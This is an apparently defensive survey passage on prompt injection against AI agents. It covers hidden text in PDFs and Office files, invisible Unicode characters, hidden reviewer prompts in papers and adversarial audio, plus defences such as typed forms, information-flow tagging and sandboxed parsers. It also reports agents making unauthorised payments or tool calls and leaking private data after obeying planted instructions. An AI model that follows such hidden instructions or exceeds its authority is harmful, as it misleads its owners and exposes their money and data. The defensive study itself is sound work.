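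Playing the sound in a room also makes an attack harder, because echoes and background noise alter the sound. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, observes that people can usually hear attacks strong enough to work this way, and tried to make them less noticeable using full access to the recogniser's parameters. An office microphone therefore seems a harder target for perturbations than the mailbox, where the recogniser receives the attacker's file unchanged.

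An attacker might also tamper with the recogniser before the developer installs it, adding a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* is about backdoors that a particular speaker's voice sets off.

Simple changes to the audio before transcription offer some protection. Wong and Shen weakened the silencing attack by removing high frequencies, but they tested only the smallest version of Whisper and did not test an adaptive attack. Olivier and Raj added random noise to recordings. Against an attack meant only to disrupt the transcript, this cut the word error rate from 80% to 21%. It also raised the rate on unattacked speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, a serious drawback when the speaker is reading out an account number.

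### Text invented from silence and noise

Even without an attack, a speech recogniser can transcribe words that nobody said. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio collected from the internet and not checked manually. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that some stretches of silence, noise or music in such data are paired with arbitrary text. The model learned to associate the two, so it can produce fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech.

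How often Whisper hallucinates text depends heavily on the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises two earlier measurements. In one, about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and roughly 38% of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements. In the other, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that the same model produced text for 61.9% of silent recordings and 99.9% of real recordings without a voice.

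The invented text is often a subtitle-style phrase, a filler or a repeated acknowledgement. An invented acknowledgement could cause serious harm in a voice agent. If the agent asks whether to pay an invoice and the owner has left the room, the recogniser might transcribe background noise as "yes", and the planner could not tell that from a spoken "yes". None of these studies tested that case.

Developers can add a voice detector that discards recordings without speech, or a list of phrases the model is known to invent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that these measures help, but only when the software running the model includes them. Retraining changes the model itself. The best retrained version wrote text for 2.4% of silent recordings and 47.8% of the real recordings without a voice, and it recovered more of the phrases that people had spoken. However, teaching a model to stay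 quiet can also make it delete real speech. The publicly available version that invented the least deleted 58% of repeated speech.

A second recogniser may not catch these errors. Several newer recognisers were trained on Whisper's transcripts, or on datasets built on them, and could have learned to make the same errors.

### A television and an account holder

Even a perfect transcript leaves out who spoke and where the sound came from. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of a voice on television asking for more milk, after which an agent places the order. If the account holder had said the same words, the transcript would have been identical. (It would also have dropped the speaker's tone and emphasis.)

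According to that paper, an agent is correct to act on speech only if the speaker was addressing it, the speaker had the authority to request the action, and the agent recovered the words correctly. Better transcription helps only with the last condition.

The paper also adapts a rule from statistics for deciding when to act and when to ask. In its simplest form, let *p* be the probability that an authorised user intended the action, *C* the loss from a mistaken action and *q* the loss from asking a question. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the agent should act only if *p* is greater than 1 − *q*/*C*. If a mistaken payment is 1,000 times as bad as a question, *p* must be greater than 99.9%. A planner that receives only the words rarely has enough evidence of who said them to reach that threshold.

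*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) includes a test with 400 pairs of recordings. Both recordings in a pair end with the same spoken command. In one, the authorised user gives the command close to the microphone, and the agent should act. In the other, a bystander gives it from farther away, and the agent should stay silent. A planner with a plain transcript receives the same text both times, so it has no basis for treating the two differently. An audio model receives the evidence it needs to distinguish them, though it may not use it.

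People differ in vocabulary and habits of speech, so wording gives a few clues to a speaker's identity. *SPARC* (2026) tested whether language models could tell from transcripts if two passages came from the same speaker. With the threshold set so that false matches were as common as missed ones, the models' error rates were about 25% to 35%. At that setting, the planner would accept a stranger as the owner at least about a quarter of the time. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) warns against using such methods where the stakes are high. An attacker can also imitate the owner's phrasing.

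### Speaker labels

The obvious remedy is to label each line of the transcript with its speaker. *Diarisation* software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels them speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on. To learn which speaker is the owner, the developer also needs *speaker verification*, which compares a voice with a stored sample.

Diarisation systems, which label who is speaking, make mistakes. *PromptTTSD* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best system had an error rate of 11.2%, mainly because it missed speech or confused speakers. That is far too unreliable for authorising a payment. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes how one person who moves relative to the microphone can appear as several speakers. It proposes having a language model merge the labels and assign identities based on what the speakers say. That may work well for transcribing a medical consultation,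 but it is risky for an agent, because a stranger could be labelled as the owner by saying things the owner would say.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists attacks that deceive both voice authentication and the checks meant to catch fake voices. One of these attacks works when played through a loudspeaker.

*Voice Agents* (2026) stresses that identifying or verifying a speaker does not establish authorisation. The owner's colleague, for example, may be correctly labelled but have no right to make payments. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested four voice agents with tools that leave this check to the agent and accept its statement of who made a request without checking the voice. The agents made tool calls that conflicted with the speaker's intent or authority in 21.81% to 71.81% of episodes. Many episodes still ended with the right result, so a test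 of results alone would have missed the problem. When the researchers stopped counting successes that involved unauthorised calls, the success rate of one agent, Seeduplex 3.0, fell from 50% to 26%.

Speaker labels are useful evidence but a weak basis for granting authority. They should come from software that analyses the sound and reach the planner separately from the transcript, since anyone can claim in speech to be the owner. Ordinary code should then look up what that speaker is allowed to do. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) finds few defences that link a sound's source, the person it was meant for, the speaker's authority and the permitted action.

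Voice messages in a mailbox are easier to handle than speech picked up by a room microphone. The mail software has a record that a message came from outside, so it can mark the whole transcript as untrusted, even if the voice sounds exactly like the owner's. A microphone in a shared room provides no such record, and a spoken "yes" from the same room is weak confirmation. For a payment, the assistant could ask the owner to confirm on a device that only the owner can unlock.

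## Text extracted from documents and other files

The invoice might also reach the firm's mailbox as a PDF or a spreadsheet. Such a file contains several texts that may differ: the words visible on the page, the stored text behind them, comments, metadata, descriptions of images for people who can't see them, and hidden cells or sheets. The document parser determines which of these the planner receives. The owner who opens the file to check it sees only some of them.

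### Two ways to read a PDF

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. The file stores text as character codes with positions, and a font supplies the shape to draw for each code. A separate table maps each code to a letter, so that people can search and copy the text. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and the letters to match. A file can therefore show one account number on the page while software extracts a different one.

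A parser can either read the stored text or render the page as an image and read the image with OCR or a vision model. The table shows both methods applied to one invoice. The counts in the middle column come from Liu and Ming's tests of ten programs that both render PDFs and extract text from them.

| What the PDF contains | Reading the stored text | Rendering the page and reading the image |
|---|---|---|
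| The amount due, in ordinary type | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless the reader gets a digit wrong |
| A visible line telling the assistant to skip its checks | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The same line in white on white | Usually keeps it (9 of 10 programs) | Drops it |
| The same line in very pale grey | Keeps it | May keep it |
| The same line beyond the edge of the page | Sometimes keeps it (3 of 10) | Drops it |
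| The same line in the file's metadata | Keeps it if the parser reads metadata | Drops it |
| An account number with a misleading letter table | Usually returns the false number (7 of 10) | Returns the number on the page |
| A stamp inside a scanned picture | Drops it | Keeps it |

Rendering removes text that leaves no mark on the page, but it keeps the visible line and may keep text that people overlook, such as the faint lettering in the screenshot attack described earlier.

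Liu and Ming's goal is for the extracted text to contain no significant claim that is missing from the page or contradicts it, and to omit nothing that would change the result of the user's task.

### Tests on commercial services

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text extracted from a PDF differ from what the page shows. Some hide text, and others reorder visible text or change how software decodes it. They tested all 25 on 16 PDF-processing programs and on the March 2026 versions of seven commercial AI services. The planted text contained false claims but no instructions, so the tests measured what reached the model, not whether the model would follow planted instructions.

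Each of the 25 methods worked on at least one program, and each service repeated planted content from 12 to 21 of the methods. A method counted as successful if it worked in any of ten attempts, but most successful methods worked in at least eight. No service produced the planted claim in 1,260 runs with the discrepancy removed.

The best evidence for rendering comes from Gemini 3. Through Google's API, the model repeated content from 12 of the 25 methods. In the web chat, no method worked on one-page documents or on documents padded to 40 and 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The pattern suggests that the web chat renders shorter documents and uses the stored text for long ones. Users got no sign of the change, and an attacker could exploit it by adding pages.

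Cost may explain the fallback to text extraction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of extracting text at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document and reading it with a vision model, and the gap widens as documents get longer. Rendering protects a planner from text in the file that doesn't appear on the page only if the developer pays to render and read every page of every file.

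The choice of model mattered less than the software used to reach it. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 methods, but Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable to 19 in Anthropic's web chat. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Running a model locally did not help, because the PDF readers built into two popular desktop programs let 16 and 17 of the methods through. A firm that tests a model through one route therefore can't assume the results hold for another.

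Filters for hidden text covered only part of the problem. Kimi K2.6 ignored most standalone hidden paragraphs, but it usually read hidden characters attached to the end of a visible reference code. An attacker needs only a few wrong characters in an account number to redirect a payment.

### Spreadsheets, slides and word-processor files

Modern Office files are compressed folders of linked text files. One of these files may hold a number while another holds the rule for displaying it. Li tested ten widely used extractors by planting unique strings in different places and checking which ones came out. In 19 places, at least one extractor read text that a person wouldn't see in the normal view. In 12 other places, at least one extractor dropped text that a person would see.

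Li used these differences to build five attacks that contain no instructions. In October 2026, Li tried each attack ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents.

| Attack | What a reader sees | What an extractor can pass on | Success over 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | A compliance report | The report plus a false security certification | 65% |
| Dropped footer | A manual with a pressure limit in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
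| Number format | A budget of $1,000 | A budget of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reordered text boxes | The contractor indemnifies the client | The client indemnifies the contractor | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

Every system was vulnerable to at least one attack. ChatGPT never repeated the hidden claim but gave the wrong budget all ten times, so resistance to hidden text is weak evidence of resistance to the other attacks. The budget attack relies on Excel's option to display numbers in thousands and hides nothing. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number without applying the display format.

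A developer can't reject every file with such features, because ordinary files have them too. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word files and hidden text in 7%. Of the spreadsheets, 6% had a hidden sheet, 5% had cell comments, and 7% displayed a number that differed materially from the stored one. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) reports a similar problem with image descriptions and hidden columns. It suggests labeling text that comes from a place the reader never sees, so that the model can discount it. The label would give the planner useful evidence, but Ye and colleagues showed that models often pay more attention to a passage's wording than to its label.

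Li proposes an extractor called Prism that uses the Office format's rules to determine what content is visible. It takes about half a millisecond per document and leaves unclear cases to a slower check, which renders the file in several programs and compares the results. For Office files, this may be a faster way to give the planner what the owner sees.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented hidden instructions in real documents come from academic publishing. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had used white text and tiny type to hide messages to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for such wording on 7 July and found it in 18 papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained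 both. The other three contained a detailed outline of a favourable review, including the minor weaknesses to mention.

Lin found no such instructions on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but treats 18 as a lower bound because authors could remove an instruction before posting a paper, and a search finds only wording the searcher thinks to look for. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were breaking rules against using AI. Lin objects that someone setting a genuine trap would use a neutral instruction, whereas these consistently favoured the author's own paper.

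Such an instruction doesn't necessarily work. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of the real instructions to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. But the original scores were already high, which left little room for improvement. Instructions that Collu and colleagues designed themselves generally worked on ChatGPT, and also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Replacing letters with lookalikes made these instructions harder to find by searching but did not stop them from working.

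A larger test avoided the problem of high starting scores by looking at papers that a model had scored below 8 without the inserted instruction. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, placed one instruction at the top of 898 conference papers, using a font that displayed it as a harmless notice. The three Gemini models raised 63% to 71% of the low-scoring papers to 8 or more, depending on the model and the conference. GPT-5.4 raised at most 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at most 8%. GPT-4o-mini raised 26% to 94%, so results from one set of papers may not apply to another.

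GPT-5.4 probably received the instruction despite its low rate. In Liu and Ming's tests, the same model repeated false claims that relied on a similar mismatch between shapes and letters. It seems to have accepted hidden claims as true but not followed a crude hidden instruction.

Lin recommends that journals compare the text extracted from a manuscript with the text that OCR reads from the rendered pages. White text and misleading fonts should show up as differences. This comparison has to happen while the original file is still available. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) explain in *CrackedPDFs* that reducing a PDF to plain text discards positions, colours and font data, which may be the only evidence that a line was invisible to readers.

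Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested detectors on generated PDFs with hidden instructions and on harmless PDFs with matching layouts. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text classified 95.9% of 1,946 files correctly. PromptGuard, which used only the extracted text, missed many of the attacks, and detectors trained only on structure also did poorly. The researchers caution that these results don't show that the combined detector would work on real documents or on new methods of hiding text.

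Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 methods. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 for rendering and OCR. It flagged less than 0.5% of ordinary web PDFs for hidden text. But it flagged 6.8% of academic papers for incomplete font data, and all 30 of those that the researchers inspected were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine more closely, not to block them.

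### Characters with no visible shape

Plain text can also be invisible, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters that most software doesn't display. These characters survive copying and extraction because software treats them as ordinary text. One block, called Tags, contains copies of the letters, digits and punctuation of English. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font draws these characters, yet several leading models have read and followed instructions written in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a test of five leading models, covers a second method that encodes an instruction as binary digits in zero-width characters.

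Unicode also has 256 *variation selectors*, which change the appearance of the character before them. After an ordinary letter, they have no visible effect. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models still convert them into tokens, often four per selector, and that a user can attach strings of them to a forbidden question. That attack is a jailbreak, but it confirms that a model can react to characters that nobody sees.

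Rendering a page and reading the image removes all these characters, because they leave no visible mark. A developer who keeps the stored text has to filter it instead. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) removes control characters and applies NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces many variant forms of a character with a common one.

NFKC normalization doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles, and it leaves variation selectors in place. It also turns 10² into 102, a serious error in a contract or technical specification. Removing all characters that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" deletes tag and zero-width characters, but also the tabs and line breaks that separate an invoice's columns and rows. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 characters in these two classes and found that 130 were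 invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. The rest included a visible Arabic number sign and marks that control text direction.

Many invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs a zero-width character, some Japanese names need variation selectors, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters. A filter that allows only basic English characters would remove the hidden channels but also damage names such as Müller and delete all Chinese text.

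Limits this strict work better for a single field, such as an account number. In a whole document, the filter keeps people from overlooking an instruction, but the planner can still read it because the instruction can be written in ordinary English letters.

### The parser as a target

The parser also reads complicated files from strangers, and a programming error in it can let an attacker use a file to compromise the machine the parser runs on. The planner's resistance to injection doesn't prevent this, because the damage happens before the planner receives any text.

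Apache Tika, one of the ten extractors that Li measured, had a critical flaw of this kind. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), the project's notice of 4 December 2025, describes an attack through a form embedded in a PDF. The form uses XML, a text format that lets a document define a placeholder to be replaced with the contents of a named file or address. Versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 of Tika's core followed such references in untrusted files, on all platforms.

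According to the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025), an attacker could read sensitive files on the server and make it send requests to other systems, including ones the attacker couldn't reach directly. The council says the attacker could also run code in severe cases. SecurityWeek also lists code execution among the typical results of this class of flaw, but Apache's notice describes only the XML attack. Reading files and sending requests are therefore the better-supported risks, and both are serious on a server that stores passwords or other customers' documents.

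Apache first disclosed this flaw in August 2025 as a problem in Tika's PDF module, but the faulty code was in the core. OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* warns that anyone who updated the module without updating the core to version 3.2.2 was still vulnerable. Developers who install Tika as part of a larger package may not know which versions of its components they have.

Even if the developer gives a parser no tools, it can usually open any file and contact any address that its user account allows, which breaks the premise that the transcriber has no authority of its own. The remedy is to run the parser in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains only the file to be parsed and has no secrets or network access. An attacker who exploited a flaw like Tika's would then have little to read and nowhere to send it. Using a new sandbox for each file also keeps one hostile invoice from altering the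 text extracted from the next, though the extracted text is still untrusted.

### Pixels out of a sandbox

Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates activities in separate virtual machines, has for years let people convert a suspicious PDF into a trusted one. A disposable virtual machine opens the file and returns only the width and height of each page and the colour of every pixel. The trusted side builds a new PDF from those values. If an attacker takes over the disposable machine and sends something else, the trusted side still treats it as colours, so the worst result is a page of visual noise.

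Dangerzone brings the same idea to other operating systems. Its maintainer, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, explains that it converts a document to pixels inside a sandbox with no network access, then turns the pixels back into a PDF. In a FOSDEM (2025) talk, its developers gave the same reason for using pixels: an attacker may already control the sandbox, so they don't accept a finished PDF from it. Dangerzone also runs its sandbox inside gVisor, an extra layer between the sandboxed program and the computer's kernel. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) presents this as a way to reduce the code that a hostile document can attack.

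The format protects a PDF viewer because the viewer only displays the colour of each pixel. No combination of colours can make it open a file or contact a server. The code that reads the pixels can also be very simple, since any three numbers in the allowed range make a valid colour. In the terms used earlier, each pixel is a closed type.

A model that reads the same pixels recognises letters, combines them into sentences and may act on what they say. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million pixels, or 6.5 million bytes that the attacker can choose, and a few thousand of those pixels are enough to write an instruction. With that many bytes, limiting the value of each one does not limit the message. Converting a hostile file to pixels in a sandbox therefore protects the computer, but the planner is still exposed to instructions written on the page. Running OCR on the pixels produces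 free text that still contains any visible instructions.

Leaving the page as an image doesn't solve this either. Models often follow commands less readily in images than in text, but Liu and colleagues found that this advantage depends on how the page looks and how many attempts the attacker gets. Enlarging the type and raising the resolution each made Qwen3-VL-8B obey a command to replace its answer at least 25 percentage points more often. When an attacker could try eight versions of a command to add a marker, the gap between text and images shrank from 37 points to 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern for two of the three kinds of command, while GPT-5-nano continued to resist commands in images.

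A person using Dangerzone will probably notice and stop if a compromised sandbox returns static or a page unrelated to the email it came with. An unattended agent, such as the firm's assistant, may read the page and make a payment.

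## Restricting the output to numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

A form with a few fields that accept only numbers, yes-or-no answers or fixed choices has far less room for an instruction than an image does. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues developed such forms into a general method in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, first published in September 2025 and later revised. The method builds on the exception for fixed categories in Willison's Dual LLM pattern.

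### How a form replaces the text

The method has four steps:

1. The developer writes a form for the task. Each field is a whole number, a decimal number, yes or no, or one item from a list of phrases that the developer has checked in advance.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot choose actions, reads the untrusted content and fills in the form.
3. The model provider's structured-output feature forces the answer into the form's format.
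4. The planner reads the completed form, but not the content, and chooses the next action.

A form can contain several fields and short lists. It can also include opaque values, which the planner can pass on but not read. Nothing limits what the planner can send to the quarantined model.

Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks where the planner has to base decisions on untrusted content. The table compares an ordinary agent with one that uses a form.

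| Task | What the planner learns from the untrusted content | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two median review scores and the number of reviews | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | Meeting times from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The type of bug, the size of the repair, and file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

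The shopping agent handled 500 requests in a simulated shop. For each review, the quarantined model gave two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The attacker's review told the agent to leave the page of the product the user wanted. Because the planner receives median scores, one hostile review with a false score would have little effect on a product with many reviews.

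In the scheduling task, the agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The hostile correspondent asked for the user's whole calendar, including private descriptions, and the ordinary agent leaked some of those descriptions in 63% of the conversations. The protected planner received only time slots, and another model that had not read the emails wrote the replies.

Bug fixing lost the most because a bug report explains in prose what is going wrong. The researchers recovered some of that detail indirectly. A model that had seen the form but not the report wrote three repair plans, and a judge that had read the report returned only the number of the best one. The agent that edits the code can therefore receive prose, as long as the model that wrote it never read the attacker's text. The protected agent still solved 45.0% of 180 real bugs, close to the 48% that Jacob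 and colleagues cite for an unprotected Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the full benchmark.

The tests used one fixed injection per task, so the absence of successful attacks is, by itself, weak evidence that the system would resist a determined attacker. The design is stronger evidence because it gives the injected words no route to the planner. The tests mainly confirm that the software implements that design correctly.

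### From text to screens, photographs and recordings

The untrusted content in all three tasks was text. The security argument should also apply to images and sound, because it assumes that the attacker fully controls the quarantined model, whether through a printed sentence, altered pixels or computed noise. The three tasks did not test how accurately a transcriber fills in such a form from a creased photograph or a noisy recording.

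The closest tests involve agents that see web pages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts labelled placeholders over the parts of a page that strangers wrote. The planner sees a screenshot of the covered page and can query a quarantined model about one placeholder at a time, specifying whether the answer should be a number, a date, yes or no, or an item from a list. On a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, injections succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against the protected one. When the researchers wrongly marked one attacked region as trusted, 6% succeeded.

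The planner in that test used images, but the quarantined model read text that the software had extracted from the page's code. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on 400 web tasks with three recent models. The design completed 53.55% of tasks, and an agent that saw the whole page completed 55.12%. Those tests included no attacks, and the paper relied on the design for security. Neither study tested a form that a model filled in from a photograph or recording that contained an attack, so only the argument supports that extension.

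### Counting what a form can carry

A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a score from 0 to 10, which has eleven values, carries at most about 3.5. In free text, each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so a caption of 130 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, carries up to about 2,030 bits.

The number of possible forms is often easier to reason about. A form with one yes-or-no answer, one score from 0 to 10 and one choice from five options can be filled in 2 × 11 × 5 = 110 ways. A developer can show the planner all 110 versions, several times each, and record what it does. The number of possible 130-token captions has more than 600 digits, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

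*Trident* (2026) applies this arithmetic while the agent runs. The system uses one model to plan, another to read untrusted content, and a third to write security rules from trusted input. Ordinary software, called the monitor, checks everything they produce. Before the task starts, an administrator sets a budget in bits. The monitor then charges the budget for each answer that the planner reads:

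- 1 bit for yes or no
- log₂ *k* for one of *k* categories
- log₂(*n* + 1) for one of *n* candidates or "none"
- log₂(*N* + 1) for a count from 0 to *N*

The monitor deducts bits from a budget based on the question, not the answer. It also deducts bits for a list's length and for whether an optional field is present, since an attacker could use either as a signal. A second budget covers reports of success or failure, at 1 bit each, when the outcome might depend on hidden content.

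If the two budgets add up to *B* bits, untrusted content can produce at most 2^*B* different courses of action when the user's responses and the models' random choices are held fixed. If the total is zero, the attacker cannot change the course of action. The designers proved both results and checked the proofs with the program Lean.

However, the bound soon becomes too large for a developer to test every case. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which the content that the agent must read usually determines part of the plan and also contains the injection. Depending on the model, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 to report success or failure. Even the low ends of these ranges total 24 bits, enough for almost 17 million courses of action.

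The bound also limits the number of outcomes but not the harm each one can do. One bit is enough to trigger a bad payment if the rules permit it. In the tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything, so the protection came from hidden text, the rules on tool calls and users' approval. A replay of the runs suggested that a 32-bit cap on each budget would have lowered attack success with GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 3.1% and task success from 54.2% to 49.0%.

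### Can closed types carry a command?

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot represent an instruction, because an instruction needs some free text. Their argument is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but larger forms need more care.

A long list of numbers can spell a sentence, with one number for each letter. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. A single whole number with no upper limit can also encode any text in its digits. Nikolić and colleagues require a minimum and a maximum for every number. Those bounds are enough for whole numbers, but a decimal between 0 and 1 can still have hundreds of digits, so a developer should also fix the number of decimal places.

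The capacity of the bug-fixing form grows quickly. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, describing one suspicious region takes a file number, one of eight roles and two line numbers, or about 34 bits. Ten regions carry about 340 bits, as much as 22 free tokens, which is enough for a short instruction. To read it, the planner would have to decode the line numbers, and nothing in its task suggests doing that. It is reasonable to assume that the planner won't, but this is an assumption about how a model behaves. The 110-form example doesn't need that assumption, because the developer can inspect every case.

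Fixed choices are safe only if the developer wrote or checked them. If software builds the list while the agent runs, for example from the names of everyone who has emailed the firm, a sender can choose a name that reads like an instruction. The quarantined model would then return a permitted choice, and the planner would read the attacker's words. Returning the item's position in the list and keeping the name hidden from the planner prevents this. Jacob and colleagues use file numbers this way, but their software later replaces each number with the file's path, which is safe only if no attacker can name a file in the project.

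The quarantined model still reads names that are hidden from the planner. Nikolić and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a username resembling the one the user wants, with extra words intended to make the quarantined model confirm the match. The planner receives a false "yes", but no command, and adds the wrong person to a project.

Small answers also add up, because a planner that can't read a name could ask for its letters one at a time, at 4.7 bits each, and reconstruct any text that way. Nikolić and colleagues forbid this in their instructions, and their software limits the planner to five questions per placeholder and ten options per choice. Five ten-way choices carry 16.6 bits, about as much as one free token. But questions about numbers can have wider ranges, and an attacker may control dozens of placeholders on a page. These limits make it harder to spell out a sentence,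 but they don't set a limit for the whole task. *Trident* sets one by keeping a single running total.

Adding a 130-token notes field to the form with 110 possibilities raises the form's capacity from 6.8 bits to more than 2,000. The quarantined model's explanation of its answer would add capacity in the same way, so Nikolić and colleagues pass on only the answer. They allow text to reach the planner only if the user approves it after seeing the question, the source and the proposed answer. The tasks that needed this involved names, an email address and file contents. In those cases the closed types no longer provide the protection, which depends on the user recognising an instruction in the text.

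### Values the planner can use but not read

Many tasks need text that the planner has no reason to read. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, 52.4% of the questions about untrusted content had answers in closed types, such as numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices. The other 47.6% needed free text, often just to copy it somewhere. Their system hides such text from the planner.

As in the Dual LLM pattern, the planner handles only the name under which the software stores the text. It can put that name into a tool call, for example as the message to a colleague, and the software inserts the text only when it runs the call.

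An opaque value can still do harm where the software inserts it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model reads a user's private notes together with an attacker's email and drafts a reply. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the planner then sends to the attacker as planned. Separating the two models prevents an injection from adding a tool call, but not from changing the content of a call already in the plan.

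Opaque text can also become readable again if it reaches a second agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator's planner never read the summary, but the coordinator's software pasted it into the request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, followed an instruction hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

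Each of the three agents had the same protection. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with each agent protected separately, and never when the software sent instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, but the demonstration shows that hiding a value from one planner doesn't guarantee that every other planner will treat it as data.

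Storing an opaque value may create the same problem. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent puts the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar as an opaque value. The planner can read that calendar, so it might read the description as ordinary text the next time it arranges a meeting. *Trident* addresses this by treating anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted when a new task begins.

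### Tracking where data came from

Software can reduce these dangers by recording where each value came from and checking that origin before each action. Keeping the attacker's text from the planner helps with *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent takes only actions in a plan made from trusted input. But the leaked notes show that it doesn't provide *data-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted data cannot change the arguments or results of those actions beyond what the user authorised.

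CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, aims for both. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. The planner writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted content arrives. An interpreter runs the program, calling tools and using a quarantined model to extract details where needed. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

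In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a program reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. An attacker in the channel can't add a step to the program, but can trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong address. The address keeps its untrusted tag, so a rule can block anything from being sent to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, also treats a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email as untrusted.

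Tags that mark data as private can miss information revealed by which output a program chooses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a program that sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on a private answer. Both numbers are constants with no private tag, but the outsider learns the answer from which one arrives.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner adapt as it goes. FIDES gives every value one label for trust and another for secrecy. It hides a tool result behind a name only if reading the result would make the planner's input less trusted or more secret. The planner can still read a hidden value, but its whole input then takes on that value's labels, and the rules may block later actions.

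FIDES also ranks output formats by capacity, from yes-or-no answers to fixed choices to free text. A rule can permit an action that depends on one untrusted bit but refuse the same action if it depends on untrusted free text. For example, the planner checks whether any email contains a meeting request and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details as an opaque value and passes that value to the calendar tool.

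In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo tasks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner with no rules. Against FIDES with its rules switched off, 21 succeeded because the planner could still open hidden text. Switching the rules on reduced that number to zero. These tests did not force answers into closed types, so they provide little evidence about how the formats rank.

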